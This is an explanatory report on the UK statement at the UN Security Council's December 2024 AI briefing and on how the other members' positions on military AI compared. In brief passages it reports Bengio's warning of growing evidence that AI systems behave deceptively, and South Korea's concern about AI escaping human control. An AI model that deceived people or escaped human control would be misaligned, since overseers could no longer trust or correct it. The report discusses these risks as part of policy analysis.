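# The UK Statement at the UN Security Council's December 2024 Briefing on AI

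## The meeting of 19 December 2024 and who spoke for the UK

On 19 December 2024 the United Nations Security Council held a briefing on artificial intelligence (AI) and international peace and security. The United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired it. James Kariuki, the UK's Deputy Permanent Representative to the UN, gave the British statement. He accepted that AI could escalate conflicts and cause harm, but spent most of his short speech on its possible benefits for peacekeeping, human rights and poorer countries. The British government published the text the same day as *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

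Mr. Kariuki delivered the UK statement, rather than Barbara Woodward, who was then the UK's Permanent Representative, the ambassador who heads the mission in New York. Her official UK government biography, *Dame Barbara Woodward GCMG OBE*, says she held that post from 2020 to 2025. *9821st meeting* (2024), the UN Security Council's verbatim record (S/PV.9821), lists "Mr. Kariuki" in the UK's place on its first page and names him again at the head of the speech. The UK government's own page also describes the text as a statement by Kariuki and gives his title as deputy.

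Kariuki had been in that job since August 2021, according to his UK government biography, *James Kariuki CMG*. Deputies often speak in the Council, and they state their government's position just as the head of the mission would. Some countries sent more senior people that morning. Ecuador and Mozambique sent their foreign ministers, and Switzerland sent a state secretary.

### The Council, its presidency and its briefings

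The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. In December 2024 those ten were Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, the Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Switzerland.

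The UN's *Peace and Security* explains that the Council is distinctive because every member state must comply with its decisions, and that it can impose sanctions or authorise military action. According to Norway's *Security Council*, a substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. This is a practical obstacle to Council decisions on AI, since Russia, a permanent member, told the December meeting that it did not consider the Council the right place for the subject.

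The presidency rotates monthly among the members in the English alphabetical order of their names. The president chairs the meetings and represents the Council to the outside world. When the United Arab Emirates held the presidency in June 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN described the work as overseeing the month's agenda, organising meetings and issuing statements, and it planned three "signature events" on its own priorities. Signature events give a president the most freedom but make up a small part of the month. Malta's report on its presidency in April 2024, the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024), records thirty formal meetings, two of them signature events.

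The AI briefing was one of the meetings the United States organised during its presidency of the Council. The presidency allowed it to schedule the meeting, invite outside experts, draft the questions and have its Secretary of State chair the session. It did not give the United States an extra vote or the power to commit the other fourteen members to anything.

Briefings are the Council's most common kind of public meeting, making up 22 of the 29 held in Malta's month as president. Invited speakers report, and the members then read out statements in turn. The format does not require a vote. If members have negotiated a text beforehand, the Council can issue it alongside the meeting. Switzerland's October 2024 briefing on scientific developments, for example, came with a presidential statement, which the president issues on behalf of the whole Council. In it, members undertook to consider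 scientific advances more systematically.

The December meeting opened at 9.35 a.m. and closed at 11.50 a.m. without a resolution or a presidential statement. Speaking for the United States, Blinken said the Council should help to set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI, but he did not propose a draft text. The meeting produced a public record of fifteen governments' positions. The British statement is best read as part of that record, and it did not bind the UK or anyone else.

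The Council had little experience of discussing AI. It had discussed technology and peacekeeping in August 2021 and technology and security in May 2022, and it held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, at the UK's initiative. Members had also discussed related subjects in Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and fall outside the Council's official programme. One in December 2023 covered AI, hate speech and disinformation.

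### The questions in the concept note

Before a signature event the presidency circulates a concept note, a paper that explains the purpose of the meeting and suggests what speakers might address. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preview by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives four of the questions in the American note. In slightly shortened form they are:

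- How can the international community ensure that AI's development and use are responsible?
- How can it govern AI in a way that contributes to peace and security and also narrows digital divides, the gaps between countries in access to technology?
- What more can states do to identify and reduce the risks of AI while avoiding a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation and deny developing countries the benefits?
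- What more can they do to put safeguards around AI in the military domain?

Only the last of these is about armed force. Two of the four mention the position of poorer countries, directly or through the digital divide, and the third treats badly coordinated regulation as a danger in addition to those of the technology itself. A delegation could therefore talk mainly about development and opportunity and still address the note. The British statement's emphasis on benefits was well within the terms the Americans had set.

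Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, took the note as evidence of bad faith. He said it was aimed at an international system of AI governance that would exempt certain industries or states. The four questions contain no such exemption. Nebenzia based his argument on American conduct elsewhere, above all in trade and sanctions, so his complaint was about whether the United States would follow rules it helped write.

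### The three briefers

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first and was the most alarmed. He said AI was helping in conflict zones by finding food shortages, predicting displacement and clearing landmines. But he also said that recent wars had become testing grounds for military AI, and that algorithms had reportedly already helped make life-and-death decisions, including the selection of targets. His central principle was that humans must keep control over the use of force, and he said that integrating AI with nuclear weapons must be avoided at all costs. He also warned of cyberattacks on essential services, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) that could set off a diplomatic crisis, and competition for the energy, water and minerals that data centres consume.

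Guterres's most concrete demand concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision. He repeated his call for a ban and said that states must establish "new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons systems by 2026". States have not met that date, even if restrictions short of a ban would satisfy the wording. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks in Geneva among the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The countries agreed to work on an instrument that may or may not be binding, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, the United States, Japan and South Korea were among several other countries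 that resisted binding rules. Three days after the talks ended, Guterres returned to the Council and asked states to start negotiating a binding instrument urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, gave a much more hopeful account. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants before long. If so, he argued, the assistants must reflect all the world's languages and value systems, and governments would not accept a handful of companies controlling what their citizens read and hear. He proposed that foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to particular tasks, be free and open-source, by which he meant that anyone may download and modify them. Data centres in many regions would train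 such a model together, and governments would align their regulations so as not to obstruct it. He cited Meta's Llama models as evidence that openness works, with 650 million downloads since mid-2023 and 85,000 models derived from them. These figures, which came from a Meta employee, show that developers wanted the models but not whether the models are safe.

LeCun called for rigorous testing before release but played down the danger. He said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival), or even that they pose a significantly greater threat than search engines or textbooks. He based this partly on the systems' lack of persistent memory, understanding of the physical world, and any real ability to reason or plan. That description of AI in 2024 is now out of date. He expected machines to overcome these limits and at some point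 surpass human intellectual abilities. He predicted that they would remain under human control because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape ours.

LeCun did not explain how anyone would build guardrails that reliable, and later expert opinion at the UN differs from his most clearly on this point. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Bengio's warning undercuts LeCun's confidence about future models, though it does not refute what he said about the models of 2024.

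Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University and co-director of its Human-Centered AI Institute, joined by video link, according to the UN's press summary. She shared LeCun's worry that a few large companies and countries dominate the field because few others can afford the computing power and data it requires. She said governments should remedy this by treating AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as something to regulate, and by paying for basic research, education and shared computing. Her model was an American pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and government data, and she wanted the same effort on a global scale.

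Li's main institutional proposal was a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research hubs that would pool expertise and resources across countries and set norms for responsible development. She did not give a budget or name founding members, or explain how a research body would gain the authority to set norms. She was more cautious than the other two about how much was known. She said researchers had identified risks such as algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, but much about their scale and impact was still unclear.

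Neither scientist said much about war. LeCun did not mention weapons, and argued that AI would contribute to peace by spreading knowledge and economic growth. Only Guterres, the third briefer, discussed at any length the military questions that are most clearly the Council's responsibility.

### The UN texts that members cited

In their statements, most Security Council members referred to work the UN had already done elsewhere. According to the Council's record, all but three of the fifteen members (Algeria, the Republic of Korea and Russia) cited the Global Digital Compact by name. Eight cited General Assembly resolution 78/265 and eight cited resolution 78/311. Six, including the UK, cited both resolutions.

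The United States introduced resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024 as its first resolution on AI. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development and draws attention to risks such as digital divides, structural inequalities and threats to human rights. China introduced resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, data and equipment to use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, although Blinken placed the adoption in June in his speech.

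Both resolutions passed by consensus, so the United States and China each accepted the other's text. The United States and Morocco then set up one group of interested countries at the UN, while China and Zambia became co-chairs of another. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations without legal force, and the titles of these two concern development and cooperation. When the Council met, the Assembly had not yet held its final vote on a draft resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea.

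World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Its provisions on AI are more modest than some earlier ideas. In a July 2023 policy brief, Guterres had suggested a possible new global body for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Security Council Report notes that the expert group he then appointed, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, did not recommend such an agency for now, though it thought states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. The group instead proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the Compact committed states to both.

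The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025. The panel's forty experts presented their first findings at the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can make or enforce rules. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, which excludes the battlefield uses that Guterres had described to the Council.

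## What the UK said and what came of it

Kariuki's speech ran to roughly 500 words, about a third of which was thanks and a review of recent progress. He praised American leadership on AI governance, and listed the Global Digital Compact, the AI summits the UK had started and the two General Assembly resolutions as signs that countries were working together. Two details in this opening were slightly off. He said eighteen months had passed since the UK convened the Council's first meeting on AI, but Security Council Report dates that meeting to 18 July 2023, seventeen months earlier. He also said that two Nobel Prizes had gone to AI innovators, "both to British scientists". Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis are British, but they shared the 2024 prizes with three scientists who are not, Hinton with John Hopfield in physics and Hassabis with John Jumper and David Baker in chemistry.

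He argued that AI brings risks but also "significant opportunities to support international peace and security". He named better decisions, improved early warning and better planning for emergencies, but did not explain how AI would bring them about. *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, which the UK Government sent to the UN in early 2025, gives a fuller explanation. It says that software can sort large quantities of data from different sources faster and more thoroughly than before, which gives planners a more accurate picture of a conflict and helps them protect civilians. Machines can also take over dangerous jobs such as dealing with unexploded munitions. The case is a serious one, because the Council has more options when it learns early of a failing harvest or a broken ceasefire.

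Speed can also make decisions worse. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), which summarises states' submissions to the UN, records speed as a chief advantage of AI, but also the worry that faster operations leave people less time to decide. The British government made similar points in its own submission and added that operators might trust an algorithm's output without understanding its flaws. Whether AI improves a decision therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has time to check its output. Officials may have days to check a famine warning, but far less time to check a suggested target. Most of Kariuki's examples involved slower decisions, for which his claim is more convincing than it would be for combat.

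### Military uses of AI

On military AI, Kariuki welcomed three existing diplomatic efforts and proposed nothing new. One was REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in 2023. South Korea's representative noted at the December meeting that the UK had co-hosted the second, in Seoul in September 2024, with South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Kariuki did not mention this, though it was probably the UK's most direct contribution on military AI that year.

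The Seoul summit produced a "Blueprint for Action". According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it sets out principles on compliance with international law, meaningful human control and accountability. GC REAIM (2025), the final report of the expert commission that grew out of the summits, lists the British Foreign Office among the bodies that took part in the commission's activities or supported them.

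Support for REAIM has since fallen. Spain hosted a third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The document contains twenty principles. Signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, including the UK, whereas more than 60 had endorsed the Seoul document. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that this was the first summit where neither the United States nor China endorsed the text, and that a fourth summit is uncertain.

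Kariuki also welcomed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments led by the United States. Without naming the Declaration, Blinken told the Council that nearly 60 governments had committed to American-backed guidelines for their militaries. For example, he said, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI, including in weapons, and armed forces should use it in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. No outside body enforces these commitments, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the Declaration and the REAIM summits with raising awareness and preparing the way for action at the UN.

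Kariuki called the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in the General Assembly "an important opportunity". The British government's page describes it as a resolution, but the UN Security Council's record has "draft resolution", which was correct that day. The UK was one of the 22 original sponsors named on the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

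The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* dates the vote to 6 November 2024. Security Council Report gives 16 October, which is the date printed on the draft. Russia argued that the resolution could fragment existing talks, particularly those in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, and objected to the criteria for "responsible" use.

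The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, five days after Kariuki spoke. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. It encouraged states to help developing countries voluntarily, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The British submission of 2025 was one of the replies.

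The resolution has had two successors. The Assembly passed resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The new resolution provided for a three-day meeting in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, which had co-sponsored the original a year earlier, among the five opponents. The UK neither opposed the text nor abstained.

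The Geneva meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from exchanges of information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. They agreed on none, and Russia rejected anything binding. Klare notes that American forces had already used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026.

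*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the First Committee approved a third resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026) quotes UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, as saying that Britain and the other four major nuclear powers have all given money to a new centre for AI, peace and security.

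The resolution Kariuki praised has led to a regular UN discussion with growing support, but to no agreed limits on military AI. He opened his statement by thanking the United States for its leadership, but within fourteen months the United States had voted against the follow-up resolution and declined to endorse the third REAIM document, while the UK stayed in both processes.

### The promised peacekeeping paper

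Kariuki's most specific news was that the UK was writing a paper on possible uses of AI in peacekeeping, at the request of the UN's Department of Peace Operations, which runs UN missions. He said AI could help missions collect and analyse data, understand what was happening around them and make decisions.

In its 2025 submission the UK Government described research by the Ministry of Defence on the same subject, which had identified three kinds of benefit:

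- Analytical tools could improve missions' awareness of their surroundings, their operational decisions and their planning for different scenarios. They could also gauge public sentiment.
- Autonomous systems such as drones could watch large or dangerous areas where a permanent presence would put peacekeepers at risk.
- Better logistics could help missions deliver healthcare and aid, which might also win the trust of local people.

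The government added that such tools could help monitor peace agreements and detect hate speech or shifts in public mood that might undermine a ceasefire. The submission includes no results from a mission that used them for these purposes.

This research may well have been the promised paper, since the subject is the same, some of the wording is close, and only a few months separate the speech from the submission. But the government attributed the findings to "research" by the Ministry of Defence and did not mention a paper or a request from the UN, so the two cannot be shown to be the same work.

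The UK Government took a similar policy position in a second document, again without mentioning the paper. In its *Review on the Future of All Forms of United Nations Peace Operations*, a contribution to a review by the Secretary-General, it asked the UN to prioritise wider use of AI, drones, satellite imagery and data analysis. It also described obstacles that Kariuki had not mentioned. Host governments sometimes deny missions the use of drones, member states pay their contributions late, and missions need staff with the skills to use data. AI cannot remove any of these obstacles, and a mission that is not allowed to fly drones will have little data for its software to analyse.

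### Human rights and the Council of Europe treaty

Kariuki next said that AI could help people enjoy their human rights, for example by making information easier to access and by improving the interpretation of medical data, which could lead to earlier diagnosis. Neither example concerns armed conflict, and he tied them to the Council's business only by saying that human rights affect peace and security. That view is reasonable but broad, since it would make almost any useful technology relevant to the Council.

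He then acknowledged that AI could also threaten rights, and said the UK was "an inaugural signatory" of the Council of Europe's AI Convention. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention is the first binding international treaty on AI and requires the countries that join to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UK signed on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. Blinken told the December meeting that the European Union, the United States and nine other countries had signed that year.

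Kariuki's wording was accurate. A country that signs a treaty of this kind signals that it intends to join, but it takes on the obligations only when it ratifies. The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The treaty is good evidence of a British commitment on civilian AI, but it excludes national defence, so it would not restrain the military uses that Kariuki had discussed a minute earlier.

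### Money for AI research in Africa

In the last part of the speech, on capacity-building, Kariuki said it was important to narrow digital divides while contributing to peace and security. Guterres had linked the two more explicitly that morning, when he warned that a world divided into countries with and without AI would be permanently unstable. There is also a practical argument for sharing, since countries with their own researchers can judge whether a foreign system suits their needs and can take a fuller part in writing the rules.

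As evidence of British help, Kariuki said the UK had donated £58 million through the AI for Development collaboration to "multidisciplinary responsible AI research labs in six African countries", with more planned for 2025. He did not name the countries or say how many years the money covered. The UN's verbatim record has "research" where the government's text has "research labs". The difference is small, but "labs" suggests lasting institutions with staff and equipment, while "research" could mean a series of grants.

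Divided evenly, £58 million comes to a little under £10 million for each country. That could pay for a good deal of research and training, but it would do much less about the cost of computing power, the barrier Fei-Fei Li had described that morning. Russia's ambassador said at the same meeting that the largest technology companies planned to put about $250 billion into AI infrastructure by 2025. The British money could help African researchers study and adapt AI, but it could not enable them to compete with the companies that build the largest models.

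### What Kariuki left out

Kariuki's only comment on the danger to security was that AI "brings risks that could escalate conflicts and cause harm", and he did not say how. Several other members were more specific that morning. Kariuki also did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

Readers can use the UK's 2025 submission to check whether these gaps reflected British policy. The Secretary-General's report reprints it among the replies received by 11 April 2025, so the government sent it less than four months after the speech.

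| Subject missing from the speech | What the UK Government wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hostile actors could poison the data of national AI systems, corrupt their hardware or interfere with communications. Nothing on AI as a tool for attacking other infrastructure. |
| Disinformation | AI could strengthen campaigns that stir up hostility towards countries and so cause conflict. |
| Terrorism | No mention by name, but a warning about "non-state actors" acquiring advanced tools. |
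| Weapons of mass destruction | No mention by name, but a warning about "novel weapons". |
| Autonomous weapons | A matter for the separate talks in Geneva. |
| Nuclear command | The UK will keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. |
| International humanitarian law | Any use of AI in armed conflict must comply with it fully. |
| Loss of control | AI-driven operations may be unpredictable and opaque, so people must stay involved to a degree that suits the context. Nothing on AI escaping human control altogether. |
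| AI Safety Institute | No mention, though the government cites the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the International AI Safety Report. |

The UK government already had views on most of these subjects before the meeting, but Kariuki did not express them. The draft resolution it sponsored in October 2024 referred to an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of military AI to non-state actors. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published detailed instructions for its staff on making AI dependable.

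The speech's short length only partly explains why it didn't name the main dangers. The submission is more than three times as long, and it answered a direct question about the challenges of military AI. But Kariuki could have named the dangers in one more sentence. He had announced that he would focus on British priorities, the opportunities AI presents and how to share them, and he did. The UK most likely chose its emphasis to suit the occasion.

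The choice meant leaving out disinformation, an obvious subject for Kariuki's speech, which centred on what AI could do for peacekeepers. AI makes false information cheaper to produce, and in a 2023 study by the Department of Peace Operations, 58 per cent of peacekeepers said that such information had a severe or critical effect on their mission's work. The UK Government cited that study in its contribution to the peace operations review.

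The UK's silence on autonomous weapons does seem to fit its policy. The government welcomed resolution 79/239 as a chance to discuss military AI "beyond" such weapons, and left the weapons to the Geneva talks. Diplomats later counted the UK among the countries resisting binding rules there. But it has not opposed every step towards an agreement. In December 2025 it was not among the thirteen states that voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution encouraging the Geneva group to finish the elements of a possible instrument.

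The British position on nuclear weapons is narrower than the promise in the submission might suggest. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that incorporate AI. The United Nations records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The UK voted against, as did France, Russia and the United States. The vote does not contradict the British promise, which concerns political control of the UK's own weapons. A government could leave the decision to fire entirely to people and still want freedom to use AI in the warning and communications systems those people rely on.

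## How the UK compared with the other Council members

Kariuki spoke sixth of the fifteen members, after Malta and before South Korea. All fifteen spoke of AI's benefits as well as its risks. Security Council Report noted the day before the meeting that all except Russia had voted that autumn for the Dutch and South Korean draft resolution on military AI. By voting for it, fourteen governments, including Britain's, had already endorsed the principle that international law applies to AI in war.

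Council members disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI, whether military AI needs binding rules, which dangers deserved attention, and who should write the rules and who should share the benefits. The positions below come from the Council's verbatim record.

| Member | Role for the Council | Rules for military AI | Dangers named | Rule-making and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No request | Non-binding declaration, summits, draft resolution | Escalation and harm, in general terms | Praise for US and Chinese resolutions; £58 million for Africa |
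| United States | Set, update and eventually enforce norms | Guidelines for militaries | Cyberattacks, surveillance, accidental conflict | Codes of conduct; wider access |
| China | No request | Human control, prudence | Arms race, hacking, hegemony | UN as main channel |
| Russia | Opposed | Premature | Technological inequality | Universal agreements led by states |
| France | More attention, including in peacekeeping and sanctions | Geneva talks, draft resolution | Disinformation, cyberattacks | Common framework |
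| Algeria | No request | Binding framework | Digital attacks, manipulated information | Developing countries as equals |
| Ecuador | No request | Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Terrorist and criminal use | Global dialogue |
| Guyana | Advance the proposals made | Global regulations | Cyberwarfare, drones, autonomous weapons | Global AI fund |
| Japan | Systematic attention to technology | Declaration, summits, Geneva talks | Outbreak of conflict, disinformation | Compatible national rules |
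| Malta | No request | Consensus in Geneva | Bias, surveillance | Technology transfer |
| Mozambique | Leading role | Binding standards | Disinformation, cybercrime, terrorism | Training, technology transfer |
| South Korea | No request | Agreed principles | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cooperation, training |
| Sierra Leone | Early action on expert advice | Clear international standards | Disinformation, unintended escalation | Global AI fund |
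| Slovenia | AI within existing mandates | Compliance with existing law | Targeting in Gaza, disinformation, terrorist propaganda | Inclusive UN talks |
| Switzerland | Anticipate and prevent | Existing law applies fully | Misinformation, hate speech | Inclusive dialogue |

### Should the Council deal with AI?

Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, was the only speaker to say that the Council was the wrong place for the subject. He argued that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to limit the discussion to the Council. He added that leaders at the Summit of the Future, who adopted the Global Digital Compact, had already outlined the UN's arrangements for AI and had not included the Council. He thought military questions belonged with the experts in Geneva or the UN Disarmament Commission.

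But nobody had proposed keeping the subject inside the Council. Slovenia's representative called the Council's role "complementary" to that of the General Assembly and other bodies. Nebenzia's point about the Summit is stronger, but the scientific panel that came out of the Compact does not cover military AI.

Blinken proposed the largest role for the Council. He said it had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and should now adapt to AI, including by enforcing norms. He did not say which norms it would enforce or against whom, and Russia could veto any attempt.

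Other members made more modest proposals. France suggested using AI to monitor sanctions and including AI in discussions of peacekeeping. Slovenia wanted members to raise AI risks within existing mandates and in debates on particular countries and themes. Switzerland, which had built a tool with the DiploFoundation to analyse data from ten Council meetings, wanted the Council to anticipate the effects of new technology and act early. Members could do much of this without agreeing on who should govern AI, so Nebenzia's objection is weaker against these ideas than against Blinken's.

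Kariuki reminded members that the UK had convened the Council's first meeting on AI, but he did not ask the Council to do anything further. The peacekeeping paper he announced was for a department of the UN Secretariat, not the Council. Five other members (Algeria, China, Ecuador, Malta and South Korea) also made no specific request of the Council, so the lack of a British request was not unusual, though it is a little surprising from the government that first put AI on the Council's agenda.

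Members were still cautious about the question a year later. On 31 December 2025 four Council members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the UK did not sign. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the four promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work but took no direct position on how to govern it. The center attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

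### Should military AI have binding rules?

Algeria, Mozambique and Ecuador asked for binding rules. Algeria's representative wanted a framework "not tomorrow, not next year, but now" to prevent uses of military AI that violate international law. Mozambique's foreign minister asked for legally binding standards on AI in armed conflict, and Ecuador's for a binding framework on the design and use of lethal autonomous weapons.

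Algeria cited the draft UN convention against cybercrime as proof that governments could still agree on new law. A committee with an Algerian chair had approved the draft that year. The example is encouraging, but it is not very similar to a treaty on military AI, which would restrict governments' own armed forces, whereas they have an obvious interest in cooperating against criminals.

The United States, Japan and South Korea relied on voluntary commitments. South Korea's representative, Hwang, hoped that countries would build on the principles agreed at that year's REAIM summit in Seoul, and said states needed to "identify, internalize and operationalize" such principles. Willing governments can begin acting on voluntary commitments at once and revise them as the technology changes, but governments can also ignore or abandon them without breaking the law.

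Several members took positions between these two. Sierra Leone wanted "clear international standards" for military AI and Guyana wanted "appropriate global regulations", but neither said the rules should be binding. Switzerland stressed that existing international law applied in full. China called for prudence, human control and respect for other countries' security concerns, but did not request a treaty.

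Four members referred to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, or to its work in Geneva. The group operates under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. France supported its work on compliance with humanitarian law and said that humans must always have ultimate responsibility for decisions to use force. Malta wanted the group to reach consensus so that there would be "adequate regulation", and Japan said it should keep its central role. Russia also favoured the group, but argued that it was premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI because the group's members had not yet agreed even on terminology.

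The countries in the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Support for the Geneva talks therefore does not show whether a government wants binding rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this worked at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but his account fits the news agencies' reports. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer promised a binding result. Russia reportedly objected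 to both phrases. By 3:30, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions.

The majority was large, although counts vary. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument that August. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put support for binding rules at about 100 states.

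In December 2024 Kariuki named only non-binding instruments for military AI and did not mention Geneva. His position was closest to that of the United States, Japan and South Korea. France's position looked similar at the time, because France had also sponsored the draft resolution on military AI and had not asked for a treaty, but their positions have since diverged. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for new rules, reports that 42 states declared the Geneva draft ready for formal negotiations. The 42 included France, Germany and twelve other NATO members but not the UK, although the UK has repeatedly called the convention its preferred forum.

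The same thing happened before the 2026 conference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, fifty states called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027. France and Germany supported the call, but the UK did not.

The UK has a reasonable case for preferring Geneva. The forum there includes Russia and the United States, and a treaty they refused to join would not restrain their weapons. But this does not explain why the UK held back when its closest European allies wanted to start negotiating there.

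### Which dangers did members name?

Blinken gave the fullest list of risks among the permanent members. He said AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, that repressive governments were using it to watch journalists and dissidents, and that a faulty algorithm in a weapon could start a conflict by accident. France's representative said generative AI was a tool of disinformation campaigns meant to destabilise societies and also helped attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

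Ten of the fifteen members mentioned disinformation or something close to it, such as manipulated information or damage to "information integrity". The UK, China, Ecuador, Guyana and Russia did not. Nine members mentioned autonomous weapons, but Kariuki did not.

Yamazaki (2024), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*, spoke for Japan at about the same length as Kariuki, but he also warned that irresponsible military use of AI could start or escalate conflicts and that disinformation could undermine democracy. He said the Geneva experts should continue their work.

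Some members focused on dangers to their own countries or regions. Hwang said irresponsible actors could use AI to spread weapons of mass destruction and mount sophisticated cyberattacks. He cited North Korea, which he said was stealing cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes, but he did not explain what role AI played in the thefts. Sierra Leone's representative warned that disinformation could destabilise fragile societies in Africa, where digital infrastructure is still developing. Nebenzia saw technological inequality as one of the main threats.

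Hwang was also the most direct about loss of control. He said that people who abuse AI were one source of future threats, and that AI "out of human control" could be another. Yann LeCun had just assured the Council that guardrails would keep even superhuman systems obedient, but Hwang was evidently not reassured. He offered no evidence or mechanism, but he was right to treat misuse and loss of control as separate problems, because rules against misuse help only if people can still direct the system.

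Slovenia made the most pointed accusation about a current war. Its representative said the risks were already real in Gaza, where reports indicated that AI was helping to identify targets, particularly in densely populated residential areas, and that many civilians had died or been injured as a result. She did not identify the reports or name Israel.

The sources differ on whether Guyana joined her. The UN's press summary lists Guyana among the countries concerned about AI in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. In the verbatim record, which takes precedence, Guyana's ambassador refers to "the Middle East" and to reports of drones monitoring and sometimes attacking civilians there. *Statement delivered by Her Excellency Ambassador Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett*, the text her government published, has the same wording. Slovenia was therefore the only member to name Gaza.

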